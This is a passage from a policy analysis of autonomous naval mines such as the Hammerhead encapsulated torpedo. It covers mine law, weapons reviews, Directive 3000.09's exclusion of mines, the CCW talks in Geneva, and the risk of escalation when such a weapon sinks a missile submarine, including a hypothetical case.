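The United States holds that it may lay controlled mines in international waters in peacetime if they don't unreasonably interfere with other uses of the sea. It also holds that it doesn't have to announce them, because they aren't a hazard to navigation until someone activates them. Some other states say that a navy may not lay any mines there in peacetime, controlled or not.

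Both sides have a point. An inactive mine doesn't endanger a passing ship, and UNCLOS requires only "due regard" for other users of the high seas. But other countries can't inspect the mine to confirm that it is inactive, and they would know it had been activated only if the owner announced it. As with DARPA's unarmed pods, the risk depends on what the owner put inside and how reliable the lock is.

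The American exception for armed mines has conditions that a secret long-dwell weapon could hardly meet. The United States accepts that it must keep forces on the scene to warn approaching ships, but ships guarding a field of Hammerheads would reveal its location. It also accepts that it must quickly remove the mines or make them harmless once the danger has passed.

Remote control therefore makes a large legal difference. A Hammerhead that stayed inert until it received an order would count as a controlled mine, and in the American view the Navy could lay it in international waters months before a war. A Hammerhead that armed itself when a timer ran out would not count as one, even if the timer ran for a year, because it would become dangerous without a further decision. The public documents don't show which kind the Navy is buying.

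The United Nations Charter prohibits threatening force as well as using it. Letts suggests that a government could therefore break the law by threatening to mine another country's territorial sea during a period of tension, even if it never lays any mines.

### The Seabed Treaty and Sweden's proposal

In 1969 the Soviet Union proposed banning all military use of the seabed beyond a coastal zone. The United States wanted to prohibit only weapons of mass destruction, partly because it had listening equipment on the ocean floor, and the 1971 treaty follows that narrower approach. Its parties may not place nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction on or under the seabed more than 12 nautical miles from the coast, or build installations there specifically to launch, store or test such weapons.

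An encapsulated torpedo with a conventional warhead is therefore outside the treaty, no matter how long it stays on the seabed or how it selects its target. Letts notes that the treaty would cover a nuclear mine placed on the seabed in breach of its terms, but not one that a navy deployed in some other way.

States have also kept naval mines out of newer agreements. A protocol to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts landmines but expressly excludes anti-ship mines at sea, and the 1997 Ottawa Convention bans only anti-personnel landmines. Around 1990 Sweden proposed a separate protocol on naval mines to update the 1907 rules, but other states did not adopt it. Hague VIII is therefore still the only treaty devoted to naval mines, and its wording still refers to "contact" mines.

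## Weapons reviews and rules on autonomous weapons

Because there is so little treaty law on such weapons, lawyers for the government that buys a weapon like Hammerhead do much of the legal checking. They do it in a weapons review, a legal examination of a new weapon before anyone uses it.

### Who must review a weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each state party to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The duty begins during development and also covers weapons bought from abroad. Most of the protocol doesn't cover fighting at sea, but Article 36 applies to naval mines because it requires a check against every rule of international law that binds the state, including Hague VIII and customary law. More than 170 states are parties, but only a small minority have publicly described a regular review procedure.

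The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, and reviews weapons under its own rules, which date from 1974. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, repeats the duty to review for weapons with autonomous functions and extends it to any "intended acquisition, procurement, or modification". American reviewers ask whether a treaty bans that type of weapon, whether it would cause needless suffering, and whether it is indiscriminate by nature. They also note any special legal limits on how forces may use it.

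Goodyear won the CAPTOR contract in 1972, before the 1974 rules, but the weapon entered service in 1979, so government lawyers probably reviewed it. No review of CAPTOR or Hammerhead appears to be public.

Governments do not normally publish their weapons reviews. Neither Article 36 nor the American rules require them to, and a candid review of a mine would contain error rates and detection ranges useful to an enemy. Governments also tend to keep legal advice confidential. There are exceptions, such as a 1997 review of a combat shotgun that the US Army published, but little about a shotgun's performance was secret. The advocacy group Human Rights Watch (2023) has urged the Pentagon to make its reviews of autonomous weapons transparent. A navy could partly do this by publishing a review's questions, conclusion and conditions while keeping the performance figures classified.

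Other governments have few alternative sources of information about these weapons. García García, Grand-Clément and Holtom explain in *Changing Tides in Maritime Warfare* that armed uncrewed vessels fall outside the warship category of the United Nations arms register because they weigh far less than 500 tonnes and generally can't launch a missile or torpedo with a range of 25 kilometres. A state could therefore import a minelaying vehicle without the sale appearing in that category.

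### Taking a weapon through a review

Suppose a navy submits for review the encapsulated torpedo from the earlier calculation, which has a single shot and a 180-day arming window. The navy's lawyers would need answers to at least five questions.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| How will the navy normally use it? | A written plan with targets, places and the longest window | Any limit on later uses |
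| Who else will pass? | Counts of underwater traffic by place and season | Neutral submarines and civilian vehicles |
| How often will it accept a non-target? | Trials with vessels and sites that the designers never used | Trials with many different submarines |
| Will it expire on time? | Full-length runs in seawater | Enough runs to show a very low failure rate |
| Will planners respect the conditions? | Limits in the hardware and records of the settings | Any check after laying |

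Lawyers judge a weapon by its normal, expected use, not by every possible misuse, so the outcome of a review depends heavily on how the navy describes that use. If the plan is to attack enemy submarines in deep water during open war, with no neutral submarines nearby, the weapon should pass easily, because no treaty bans it and its owner can direct it at military targets. If the plan is to close an international strait, it is much harder to approve. A reviewer should be suspicious of a plan that leaves out the places where the fleet most wants to lay the weapon.

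Planners can count surface ships and track friendly submarines, but they have no similar data on neutral submarines. In the earlier example, one neutral submarine of the enemy's class raised the chance of a wrong shot from 4 to 32 percent. A rough intelligence estimate of neutral patrols may therefore help the reviewer more than another year of work on the classifier. Without such an estimate, a cautious reviewer would assume that some neutral submarines will enter the area and that the weapon will accept them as readily as enemy ones.

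To show with 95 percent confidence that the weapon accepts no more than 2 percent of non-targets, the navy would need about 150 independent passes without a false acceptance. For 0.2 percent it would need about 1,500. Collecting that many passes is easy with surface ships, because a container without a torpedo could lie beside a busy shipping lane and log what it would have attacked. It is close to impossible with submarines, because repeated passes by one borrowed boat aren't independent and few navies would lend theirs. The navy will therefore have much better evidence about merchant ships, which an anti-submarine weapon ought to ignore anyway, than about neutral submarines, which most resemble its targets.

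The law doesn't say how low the rate of unintended engagements must be. Directive 3000.09 refers to reducing them "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this doesn't mean removing all risk by never attacking. That is reasonable, but it lets officials in the department that wants the weapon decide what is acceptable.

Reviewers can't expect a navy to test tens of thousands of timers for six months each. They would do better to examine the design, particularly whether a second control can disable the weapon if the first fails and whether the container disables itself if it breaks loose.

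A reviewer would probably approve the weapon with conditions. The reviewer might allow it only in wartime, away from straits that neutral submarines use, for at most 90 days, and with a record of every position.

Such conditions matter more for a mine than for an ordinary torpedo. A submarine captain considers the law again before firing a torpedo, but the last person to consider it for a mine may be a planner using a folder someone else prepared years earlier. If the timer accepts a setting of 365 days, the 90-day limit is only a written instruction, which a planner in a hurry may not have read. Engineers could cap the timer so that nobody can exceed the limit without altering the weapon.

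### What would need a new review

Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to approve a new version of a covered weapon if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those of the version already approved. A new classifier could require this approval, and so could a decision to attack surface ships as well as submarines.

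The list doesn't explicitly include a longer arming window. Extending the window from 90 to 180 days raises the chance of a wrong shot, even if the software stays the same. Officials could choose to treat the extension as a change of mission, but this isn't automatic. A legal review of a long-dwell weapon should therefore state the longest window it covers, so that any extension beyond that limit requires another review.

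Remote updates are harder to handle. The Navy's 2019 plan for Hammerhead included changing the mine's targeting parameters after it was laid. If every new setting counts as a modification, lawyers would have to clear each update during a war. If none does, the Navy could make an approved weapon behave quite differently without another review. The practical answer is to approve a range of settings in advance and require a new review for anything outside it. The same limits would suit software that adjusts itself to local conditions, because it could otherwise drift from the version the lawyers reviewed.

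### Directive 3000.09 and its exclusion of mines

American weapons with autonomous functions often face a policy review as well as a legal one. Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets with no further action by an operator. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it before fielding. They check that the design accounts for risks to non-targets and lets commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Some weapons are exempt from these approvals, such as supervised systems that defend a ship against incoming missiles.

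The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* has excluded mines since its first version in 2012, and the January 2023 version still does. The exclusion is the single word "Mines" in a list of things the directive does not cover. The directive doesn't define the word or distinguish land mines from naval mines, or a contact mine from CAPTOR. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* repeats the exclusion without explaining it.

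An encapsulated torpedo is a mine only in a very broad sense of the word. The scope clause that excludes mines also includes "guided munitions that are capable of automated target selection", which fairly describes a Mark 54 torpedo searching for a submarine. A lawyer could argue that the container is an excluded mine and that the torpedo becomes an included munition once it leaves, much like the division that makes sense under Hague VIII. But the Navy lists the whole of Hammerhead as a mine, and a specific exclusion usually overrides a general inclusion, so the Navy can probably field Hammerhead without the senior review. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published its own interpretation.

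If the directive did not exclude mines, Hammerhead would almost certainly count as autonomous. When an aircraft crew finds a submarine and drops a Mark 54 on it, the directive treats the torpedo as semi-autonomous because the crew selected the target. Hammerhead's planners only set it to attack a certain class of submarine, and under the directive "a specific type of target" doesn't count as a group that an operator has selected.

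Hammerhead might also have trouble passing. Before the Navy fields it, the officials must verify that operators get "transparent feedback on system status" and have clear procedures for activating and deactivating the weapon's functions. They must also confirm that someone will monitor changes in the operating environment. A mine that can't communicate can't report its status or receive an order to stop. The weapon must also complete its attacks within the period commanders intended, and a timer would help with that. The officials must also see proof that engineers can quickly reprogram the system to correct bad behaviour, which is possible for mines still in the depot but not for those in the water. A reliable two-way link would solve most of these problems. Without one, the Navy would need a generous reading of the rules or a waiver, which the Deputy Secretary of Defense can grant for urgent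 military need.

The exclusion doesn't remove the legal review, because other directives require it. But whether a weapon needs senior approval can depend on how the Navy classifies it. An Anduril Dive-XL that patrolled with torpedoes and picked its own targets would need that approval. If the same vehicle settled on the seabed and waited for a submarine, the Navy could try to classify it as a mine, which would exempt it.

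### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The defence act for fiscal year 2026 includes a provision on waivers for autonomous weapons, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The provision probably makes little difference to mines, because they fall outside the directive and don't need a waiver from it.

A larger change may come from the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. In late July, an article on Just Security described the update as pending, and no new text appears to be public as of early December. The 2023 wording, which excludes mines, is still the latest available.

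The memorandum doesn't mention mines, and the direction of the update is hard to predict. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes an earlier Pentagon policy requiring AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, which implied that the department would reconsider its existing restraints. But the memorandum also requires military AI to be "controllable", meaning that someone can monitor it and take corrective action. A bill proposed in the U.S. Senate (2026) would go further by requiring personnel to "consistently monitor" any AI-enabled autonomous weapon after deployment. A mine without a communications link would fail either requirement if it applied, but Hammerhead has not been confirmed to use AI.

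*Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), notes that the directive has never had a fixed revision schedule before. It argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should cover any software that selects and engages targets, whether the software runs in a munition or in the system that commands it. Read literally, that definition would cover a mine's electronics, but the paper's examples are drones and battle-management software, and it does not propose changing the exclusion for mines.

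The Pentagon's 2023 directive doesn't require a human operator in the loop. It sets out how the Pentagon can approve weapons that attack without further action by an operator, and it doesn't apply to mines. Official statements can make the current rules sound stricter than they are. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official said that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities".

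### The Red Cross definition and the talks in Geneva

The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. After a person activates it, its sensors trigger an attack when something matches a general target profile, so the user doesn't know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when. An encapsulated torpedo closely fits this description. The ICRC calls mines rudimentary autonomous weapons, whereas the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons excludes them.

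In 2021 the ICRC recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects their users can't adequately predict. The first ban probably wouldn't cover an anti-submarine weapon, because its target is a vessel, although people are aboard. It is less clear whether the second would, because a minefield's effects become harder to predict the longer it stays armed. For other autonomous weapons, the ICRC recommended limits on targets, duration, area and scale, as well as human supervision and a means of switching the weapon off in time. Planners can set the limits before laying the weapon, but supervision again depends on a communications link.

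Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the 1980 treaty whose landmine protocol does not cover anti-ship mines. They have not agreed on a definition. Recent drafts describe weapons that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention, which would cover Hammerhead unless negotiators added an exception. In 2023 the CCW's expert group agreed that states should, where necessary, limit what such weapons target and where and for how long they operate.

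The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva in November 2026. Travers wrote beforehand in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’* (2026) that states would consider what could become the basis of a future instrument. By the middle of the week, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, a statement by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty. But the conference decides by consensus, so a single government can block an instrument.

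Russia blocked the meeting's agenda on the first day and later refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). On 21 November, after the meeting had run over, states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to both American and Russian opposition. The expert group will keep drafting until 2028, and its recommendation will cover whether the text should be binding, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026) from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

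A binding CCW rule that covers undersea weapons is unlikely before 2028 and may never come. Because the CCW works by consensus, any state could insist on keeping mines out of the text, and could cite the landmine protocol and the American directive as precedents.

### Whether mines should stay outside the rules

There is a reasonable case for leaving mines out of Directive 3000.09. Navies have used them since the nineteenth century, and states regulated them in 1907, long before the debate over autonomous weapons. Mine law is also stricter in some ways than the directive, which doesn't require anyone to warn shipping, record where a weapon lies or remove it after a war. And the behaviour of a simple contact mine is so well understood that a review by three senior officials would be unnecessary.

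A 2015 UNIDIR paper raised a difficulty with this argument. It notes that contact mines are tightly regulated even though they are among the least autonomous weapons. CAPTOR is much more autonomous and attacks with no human in the loop, yet its deployment "has not raised concerns about human control". UNIDIR asks whether this is partly because the weapon has limited mobility.

CAPTOR's limited mobility is probably an advantage. The negotiators of 1907 worried a great deal about drifting mines, and CAPTOR's container is supposed to stay where the navy puts it. The torpedo has a published range of about 7.3 kilometres, so it can only reach targets within a circle of roughly 170 square kilometres, which a planner can draw on a chart. But limited mobility restricts only where the weapon attacks. It doesn't protect a neutral submarine that enters the circle, or an enemy submarine that enters it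 after a ceasefire.

Timing is a simpler explanation for the lack of protest about CAPTOR. It left service around 2001, about a decade before the campaign against autonomous weapons began and before the Pentagon had a directive on them. It also had no known victims, and little technical information about it was public. Governments held a conference on contact mines and, after much argument, decided they were acceptable, but they never did this for weapons like CAPTOR. The lack of protest is therefore poor evidence that states accept Hammerhead.

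The claim that mines have their own rules is stronger, but those rules have gaps where an encapsulated torpedo differs from an older mine. Hague VIII doesn't mention error rates, software changes or testing, all of which Directive 3000.09 covers. The Pentagon could close much of this gap by keeping the exclusion for mines with a fixed charge and dropping it for mines that release a guided munition. This would add little work, because Hammerhead appears to be the only such American weapon now in production.

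The Navy could fairly object that the directive's requirements for status reports and deactivation would force it to use a communication link that might reveal the minefield. Officials could address this by accepting a short arming window and a proven self-disabling mechanism in place of constant contact. They would then at least have to decide how long a window is too long. If the Pentagon follows the June memorandum, they will have a chance to make this change every year.

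## Crisis risks at straits and on submarine routes

A weapon can pass its legal review and still make a crisis worse. The risk is greatest in a strait that several navies use, or on the route of a submarine that carries nuclear missiles. But some strategists reasonably argue that mines laid in advance make a crisis safer.

### The case for laying weapons early

Barry Posen, a political scientist at MIT, warned throughout the 1980s that a conventional war with the Soviet Union could turn nuclear. He nevertheless favoured barriers. The US Navy planned to send attack submarines into the Barents Sea, close to Soviet bases. Posen told Filipoff, in *Barry Posen on Risking Escalation and Scrutinizing Plans*, that he would have held those submarines in reserve and relied more on barriers further out, including the one in the Greenland-Iceland-United Kingdom gap. The Navy also wanted CAPTOR in that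 gap.

Posen was worried partly about timing. Soviet missile submarines were much easier to trail as they left port than to find later, so he feared that the Navy would press to send its own submarines forward before any fighting began. Such a surge, he said, "might have produced an entirely unnecessary war". He doesn't mention mines here, but a minefield already in place would relieve the same pressure, because its owner has no need to hurry.

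Mines are also cheap. The latest 188 Hammerheads cost about $230 million, a small fraction of the price of one new attack submarine. War on the Rocks' *Delay, Disrupt, Degrade* recommends mines as a low-cost way for Taiwan to slow an invasion, but says they would probably do less against a blockade or harassment short of war.

A minefield also leaves the next move to the other side. *Reconsidering Offensive Mine Warfare* (Richer, 2023) quotes several writers who think mines are unprovocative for this reason. One of them, Mark Howard, writes that "it is the enemy who must be the aggressor". Another, Matthew Cancian, thinks the main advantage of minelaying is that it threatens harm without immediately causing any.

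This applies an older idea. In *The Art of Commitment*, the American strategist Thomas Schelling borrows the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance". Before a collision, there is often a period when only one party can still prevent it, and the law holds that party responsible. Schelling argues that if both sides want to avoid a clash, the advantage often goes to the side that leaves the last chance to the other. In his example, protesters lie down in front of a bulldozer, and once they can't get up in time, only the driver can prevent their deaths.

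### Why a secret barrier loses this advantage

A submarine captain can turn back from a minefield that a navy has announced, but doesn't know to avoid a secret one. If the weapons in a secret field can't receive a recall order, the owner may be unable to prevent an attack either. In that case nobody has the last clear chance to prevent it, and the owner can't fairly claim that the victim chose to enter.

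According to Schelling, an automatic threat works only if the other side understands what will happen if it crosses the line and can control its own actions. Even after a public warning, a government may lack that control under water. It could learn of a new minefield within minutes, while its submarine on patrol might not receive the news for hours or days.

Maritime Magazines' *An Unclear Present Danger* treats open minelaying as a way to deter an enemy before a war and covert minelaying as a way to restrict its movements. The Navy wants to lay Hammerhead secretly, so the weapon will not deter anyone unless someone reveals its presence. But laying mines openly is harder before a war. A writer on the U.S. Naval Institute's blog describes the "paradox of offensive mining": mines must be in place before a conflict to be effective, but laying them then generally counts as an act of war.

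A government could lay the weapons secretly and then announce only the general area, which would recover most of the deterrence without revealing their positions. But it would have to make the announcement before the rival's submarines sailed, and in peacetime doing so could amount to admitting an unlawful act, depending on where the mines lay and whether they were armed.

### What open minelaying did in 1972 and 1940

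Announced minefields still carry diplomatic risk. When President Nixon announced the mining of Haiphong in May 1972, he addressed part of his televised speech to the Soviet leaders. He was due in Moscow later that month to conclude the first agreements limiting the two countries' strategic weapons. Richer writes that Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, came closer to cancelling the summit than the Americans realised.

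The Soviet Central Committee debated on 19 May whether the summit should go ahead. Georgy Arbatov, one of Brezhnev's advisers, later said that its members let it proceed because they didn't want to endanger a friendship treaty that West Germany was then ratifying by a narrow margin. By his account, Brezhnev would have cancelled if the vote in Bonn had gone the other way. This is one adviser's recollection, and the mining was part of a larger air campaign that also angered Moscow. Still, the episode is a good reason to doubt that other governments will see a minefield as a passive obstacle.

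Germany's fear of losing a shipping route helped cause its invasion of Norway in 1940. Britain wanted to mine Norwegian waters to stop German ships from carrying Swedish iron ore through them. Admiral Erich Raeder had told Hitler that losing this route could decide the war, and in March he predicted that Britain would try to close it. The invasion came within about a day of the first British mines, but the mines didn't cause it, because the German plan was already in motion by 3 April, before any mines were in the water.

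### How a hidden field could worsen a crisis

A rival might find the weapons in peacetime. In December 2016 a Chinese navy ship seized an unarmed American underwater drone in the South China Sea. China returned it within days, but *Tides of Change* (Zhao, 2018) reports that a commentary linked to the *People's Daily* claimed a right to seize such drones because they have no freedom of navigation. If a crew found an encapsulated torpedo instead, its government would have to guess how many more there were. The owner might truthfully say that the weapons were inactive, but the finder could confirm this only for the one it had recovered.

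Suspicion of minelaying can cause harm even if no mines have been laid. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Get Serious About Countering China’s Mine Warfare Advantage* points out that China could lay mines under cover of a naval exercise. If Taiwan and the United States take that possibility seriously, any large exercise nearby could look to them like the start of a blockade, and they would have little time to decide whether it was.

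An armed weapon could also sink the wrong vessel. UNIDIR warns that an unintended attack in a period of tension could trigger retaliation and a broader conflict, though it names no incident. Some evidence suggests that governments can handle underwater accidents without escalating. *Calibrating Deterrence* (Kunz and Esser, 2026) mentions collisions between American and Russian submarines in the far north. These happened in 1992 and 1993, and neither led to a confrontation. But both submarines survived each time, and relations between the two countries were unusually good.

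It may also be unclear who was responsible. When the South Korean warship *Cheonan* sank in March 2010, killing 46 sailors, investigators took about eight weeks to conclude that a North Korean torpedo had hit it. North Korea denied responsibility. The *Cheonan* sank in shallow water and had survivors, but a submarine lost in deep water may have none, and the cause could be an accident on board. In August 2000 Russian officials suggested that a foreign submarine had collided with the *Kursk*, but investigators later found that one of its own torpedoes had exploded.

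If an encapsulated torpedo sends no report, even the government that laid it may not know what happened, and could sincerely deny an attack that its own weapon carried out.

If a weapon that is still armed after a ceasefire sinks a submarine, the victim's government will probably assume a deliberate breach before it considers that the weapon was following a timer set during the war.

### When the submarine carries nuclear missiles

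Governments put nuclear missiles on submarines because an enemy can't easily find and destroy them all in a first strike. As long as enough submarines survive to retaliate, a government has little reason to fire first. It has more reason to do so if it thinks it is about to lose them.

In *Inadvertent Nuclear War?* (1982), Posen warned that a conventional war could push leaders towards nuclear decisions they never meant to make. His later book, *Inadvertent Escalation* (1992), argues that such escalation needs neither a mindless accident nor a deliberate choice. If a navy hunting submarines to protect its convoys sinks some that carry nuclear missiles, the other government sees its ability to retaliate shrink and can't tell whether this is a side effect or the purpose. Posen told Filipoff that he feared the Soviets might use nuclear weapons to warn the United States "to back off".

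Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, notes that in 1986 the US Navy's published strategy called for attacking Soviet missile submarines throughout a war. Current American strategy documents don't emphasise this. But according to a 2020 article that Stefanick cites, the Navy was contemplating such attacks on Russian missile submarines. Stefanick also quotes the American commander in the Pacific, who said in 2018 that China's armed missile submarines "must be countered". Russian or Chinese officers who had read these statements would have reason to doubt that the sinking of one of their missile submarines was a mistake.

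How much a barrier threatens missile submarines depends on where it is. Russia keeps more than half of its missile submarines on the Kola Peninsula, in its far north-west, and they probably patrol in the Barents and Kara Seas. They don't need to cross the Greenland-Iceland-United Kingdom gap, so weapons there would mainly threaten attack submarines, while weapons off Kola would threaten both types. Clingendael's *Pathways to Disaster* (2023) argues that Russia has become more likely to face "use-it-or-lose-it" choices, partly because NATO's enlargement has brought the alliance closer to Kola. According to Kunz and Esser, Russian strategists also treat a surprise disarming attack by NATO as a real possibility.

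The Chinese case is harder because the routes of attack and missile submarines overlap more. In 2018 Zhao wrote that the limited range of China's JL-2 missile would force its missile submarines out into the Pacific in a serious crisis, through the straits in the island chain that runs past Japan, Taiwan and the Philippines. An opponent would most want to stop Chinese attack submarines in the same straits. Longer-range missiles, which China was already developing, reduce the need to leave. Zhao also warned that China could mistake a hunt for its attack submarines for a hunt for its missile submarines. A mine would make this mistake more likely, since its sensors might trigger on either kind.

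Losing one submarine could matter a great deal to a small fleet. China had four missile submarines in 2018. If a third of them were at sea at any time, a common ratio, one or perhaps two would be on patrol, and a single torpedo could sink every missile submarine China had at sea. China would still have its land-based missiles, for which it has since built hundreds of silos, so it would not be close to losing its deterrent. Its leaders might be less sure of this if they believed an attack on the silos was coming next.

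Some proposals to mine Chinese waters don't address the risk to China's missile submarines. Chan describes an American officer's plan to lay mines in the Yellow Sea and the Pearl River Delta after an attack on Taiwan, to force negotiations and prevent escalation. Stefanick lists the Yellow Sea among the areas where China's missile submarines are believed to operate, and Zhao notes that satellites have often spotted them at a base there. Mines laid there to prevent escalation could therefore endanger submarines carrying Chinese nuclear weapons.

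Recent research is more reassuring about submarines in general. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, examined quantum sensors, satellites, artificial intelligence and advanced acoustics, and concluded that none meaningfully threatens missile submarines that are hard to find today. Only AI processing of passive sonar offered a real but gradual improvement. Stefanick expects these submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* raises more concern that large numbers of underwater vehicles could one day track them.

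Sanchez and Stefanick make the stronger case, but this argument is mostly about whether an enemy could find a whole fleet. A mine, which doesn't search for anything, is very unlikely to destroy a fleet but could quite easily destroy one submarine on a route that planners have guessed correctly. Military Times' *US Navy fears ballistic missile subs can be hit by drones* (2026) reports that the Navy wants better ways to detect and avoid mines as its missile submarines travel to and from port.

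Mines could also sink an American attack submarine. Stefanick expects Russia and China to consider using them to protect the waters where their own missile submarines patrol.

### A hypothetical loss

In a hypothetical case, two nuclear-armed countries, A and B, are close to war. A fears that B's attack submarines will slip into the open ocean, so it uses an uncrewed vehicle to secretly lay 20 encapsulated torpedoes across a channel in international waters. The torpedoes arm on day 3 and expire on day 60. A intends them for attack submarines, but their sensors accept any large submerged vessel as a target, and B's missile submarines also use the channel.

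On day 12 talks succeed, and both countries agree to pull back. A uses an underwater relay near the field to send the weapons an order to disarm. The relay has failed, so the order reaches none of them. A's officials know only that no weapon has replied.

A's officials could privately warn B, but they would have to admit on the first day of the agreement that A had mined the channel. Or they could say nothing and wait 48 days for the timers to run out. Suppose they expect one of B's submarines to pass every 120 days in peacetime and think the field has a 50 percent chance of attacking it. The expected number of attacks is 48/120 × 0.5 = 0.2, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^−0.2, or about 18 percent. Officials who have just avoided a war may well prefer that risk to a certain scandal, and in this case they wait.

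| Day | Event | What A knows | What B knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A lays the weapons | The planned positions | Nothing |
| 12 | Talks succeed and the recall fails | No weapon has replied | Only that there is an agreement |
| 31 | A torpedo sinks one of B's missile submarines on its way home | A listening station has recorded an explosion | Nothing, because the submarine was keeping radio silence |
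| 33 | Analysts in A trace the sound to the channel | One of its weapons has probably fired at something | Nothing |
| 35 | The submarine fails to return | B has started a large search | A missile submarine is missing |
| 36 | B sends its other missile submarines to sea | B is dispersing its nuclear forces | The rest of the fleet may be in danger |
| 41 | Searchers find an unfired weapon | B has found the minefield | A mined the channel, but not when |

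The worst moment may be day 36, when B is dispersing its submarines to protect them. To A, this looks like preparation for war, so A may raise its own alert. Some of B's submarines may also leave through the same channel, where 19 weapons are still armed.

On day 41 A explains that it laid the weapons before the agreement and tried to disarm them. Both statements are true, but a government that had attacked on purpose would say the same thing, and the weapon that B recovered holds no trace of an order that never arrived. B will also ask why A kept quiet for 29 days. A warning on day 12 would have saved the submarine. Even on day 33, too late for its crew, a warning would have protected the others and given B some evidence of good faith.

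The agreement would probably collapse, and both countries would return to the crisis with much less trust. Nuclear war is not the likely result, because B still has other missiles, its leaders have just shown that they want to avoid a war, and nuclear use would take several more bad decisions.

The case also requires a field on a shared route, a broken recall and officials who stay silent, all at once. No encapsulated torpedo is publicly known to have sunk a vessel or set off a crisis like this one. That is only mildly reassuring, because navies seem to have kept most of these weapons in storage, and a government that found one or lost a submarine to one might not say so. There is equally little evidence that such weapons deter anyone. Posen knows of no thorough search of Soviet archives to establish whether the American threat to Soviet submarines worked as a deterrent, and he says the escalation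 he feared was fortunately never put to the test.

### Restraints and what they cost

During the Cold War, American and Soviet scholars proposed sanctuaries for missile submarines, limits on attack submarines and bans on active sonar. Zhao explains that neither government endorsed these proposals. Some would have been very hard to verify, some would have restricted navigation or third parties, and others would have helped one side more than the other. Conditions are hardly better now. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired in February 2026, and Kunz and Esser find no risk-reduction arrangement that covers the far north. They consider unilateral steps by NATO the most realistic option.

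| Restraint | Effect in the hypothetical case | Military cost | Whether a rival can verify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared areas | B's submarine avoids the channel | The enemy can go around the field or clear it | Only partly, because undeclared fields may exist |
| A window of 20 days | The weapons expire before day 31 | Gaps in the barrier, or repeated laying | No |
| Arming only on command | The weapons never arm, if A sends no order | No barrier if the order fails to arrive | No |
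| No weapons on missile-submarine routes | A leaves the channel alone | Attack submarines can use the same route | Only by searching the route |
| Notification when a crisis ends | B learns of the field on day 12 | Small, because A no longer needs the barrier | Partly, by searching the named area |

Declared areas suit a government that mainly wants to deter, since they give the other side the choice that Schelling's argument requires, but they are much less suitable for a navy that wants to sink submarines. A short window is easier to reconcile with secrecy, but the barrier may lapse while its owner still needs it.

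Arming on command would help most in a crisis that ends without a war, because the weapons would be harmless throughout. The owner would have to trust the communication link enough to wait, rather than arm everything at the first alarm. Arming on command would not solve the problem of the weapons being discovered in peacetime.

An owner cannot reliably keep these weapons off a rival's missile-submarine routes, because only the rival knows exactly where the routes are, and it has strong reasons to keep them secret. Zhao doubts that China would even declare separate operating areas for its missile and attack submarines. An owner could instead keep the weapons out of broad areas around the missile submarines' bases. This would barely restrict a barrier between Greenland and the United Kingdom, but it could rule out the best positions in the straits off China. Some nuclear risk would also remain,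 because Russian attack submarines can carry nuclear weapons too, as CSIS's *Trump Moves “Nuclear” Subs* explains.

Existing notification agreements don't fit these weapons. The Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which more than twenty countries have adopted, relies on radio, lights, flags and sound signals between vessels. Zhao points out that an uncrewed vehicle can't easily use these, and a silent mine can't use them at all. García García and colleagues propose adding armed uncrewed vessels to the United Nations arms register, perhaps as a new category. Other governments would then know more about who was buying minelaying vehicles, but not where anyone had laid mines.

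It might be easier to reach a narrower agreement in which each government promises to tell the other privately, when a crisis ends, about any area where its weapons may still be live. It would not have to reveal their design or exact positions, and the other side could keep its submarines away until the weapons expired. The officials in the hypothetical case ignored the peacetime duty to warn, which the Corfu Channel judgment recognised, because they feared the scandal. If both governments had agreed in advance to exchange such warnings, sending one would have been less incriminating.
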